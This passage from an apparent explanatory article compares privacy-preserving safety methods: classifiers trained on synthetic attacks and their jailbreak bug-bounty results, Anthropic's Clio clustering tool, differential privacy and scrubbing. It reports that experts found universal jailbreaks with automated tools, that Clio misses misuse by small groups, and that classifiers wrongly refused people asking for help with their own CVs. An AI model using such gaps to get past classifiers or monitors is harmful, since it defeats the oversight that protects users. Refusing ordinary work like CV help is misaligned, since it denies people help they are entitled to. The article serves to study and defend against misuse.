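| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version also needed only 3.5% as much extra computation as the earlier design. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker than it looks in the table. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the reward programme also found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against the version whose first check uses little computation, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

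These results cover weapons that can cause mass casualties, where a short list of rules can describe the danger fairly well. It would be harder to write rules that separate a stalker from a woman who needs her former husband's address for a court hearing. Synthetic attacks may also lack the range of tactics that real users combine. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more like real traffic could improve the classifiers. Reflection trains Beam on both synthetic attacks and attacks written by people.

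Both teams still used some real conversations. They used WildChat to decide how suspicious a message had to be before the classifier blocked it, and Claude.ai traffic to measure wrongful refusals.

### Clio and summaries of conversations

Somebody still has to notice a new kind of misuse before writing a rule about it. Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in December 2024, lets staff look for patterns without reading individual chats. A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a last check removes descriptions that could identify someone. Staff see a label such as "requests for fundraising letters" and the size of the group.

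Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A model separately checked the final descriptions for private information and found very little. That is encouraging, but a model that misses a private detail when summarising may miss it again when checking.

In real use, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers, which had flagged people asking for help with their own CVs and missed some harmful translation requests.

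The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides unusual kinds of misuse. If three people discover a new way to misuse the chatbot, their conversations will disappear into a larger group or drop out altogether. Lowering the minimum would reveal more misuse, but also more about individuals. Clio also doesn't reduce what the company collects. To suspend the spammers, staff would need to trace the pattern back to particular accounts.

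### Comparing and combining the techniques

| Technique | Personal data needed | Coverage of rare harms | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | The original text, at least until scrubbing is finished | Good, unless the removed details explain the harm | Beam refused or redirected 87.8% of harmful privacy requests, but there was no unscrubbed model to compare | Missed details, and people who are recognisable from their stories |
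| Differential privacy | The original records, throughout training | Poor when only a few records show the harm | Google found no memorised text in VaultGemma, which scored 11.2 on trivia against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B | Lost rare facts and more false statements |
| Synthetic data | Little for training, but real conversations for testing | Good for harms that someone has described | Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts on the final classifier, which refused 0.05% of traffic | Attacks unlike the generated ones |
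| Clio | All the conversations it analyses, though staff see only summaries | Good for patterns across many accounts, poor for a few users | It recovered known topics with 94% accuracy and exposed a spam network | Misuse by groups too small to appear |

A company could use several of these methods together. If Clio showed many users asking for suspicious donation forms, an investigator could write a rule about charity fraud and have a model generate thousands of examples. The company could then train a classifier on those examples without using anyone's conversations.

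The company would still have to find out how often the classifier blocked honest charities. This test takes more real traffic when the classifier is better, because refusals are rarer. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three refusals, and getting 100 would take about 200,000 conversations. But the classifier can run automatically on conversations as they arrive, so the company would need to keep, scrub and have someone read only the 100 or so that it flagged.
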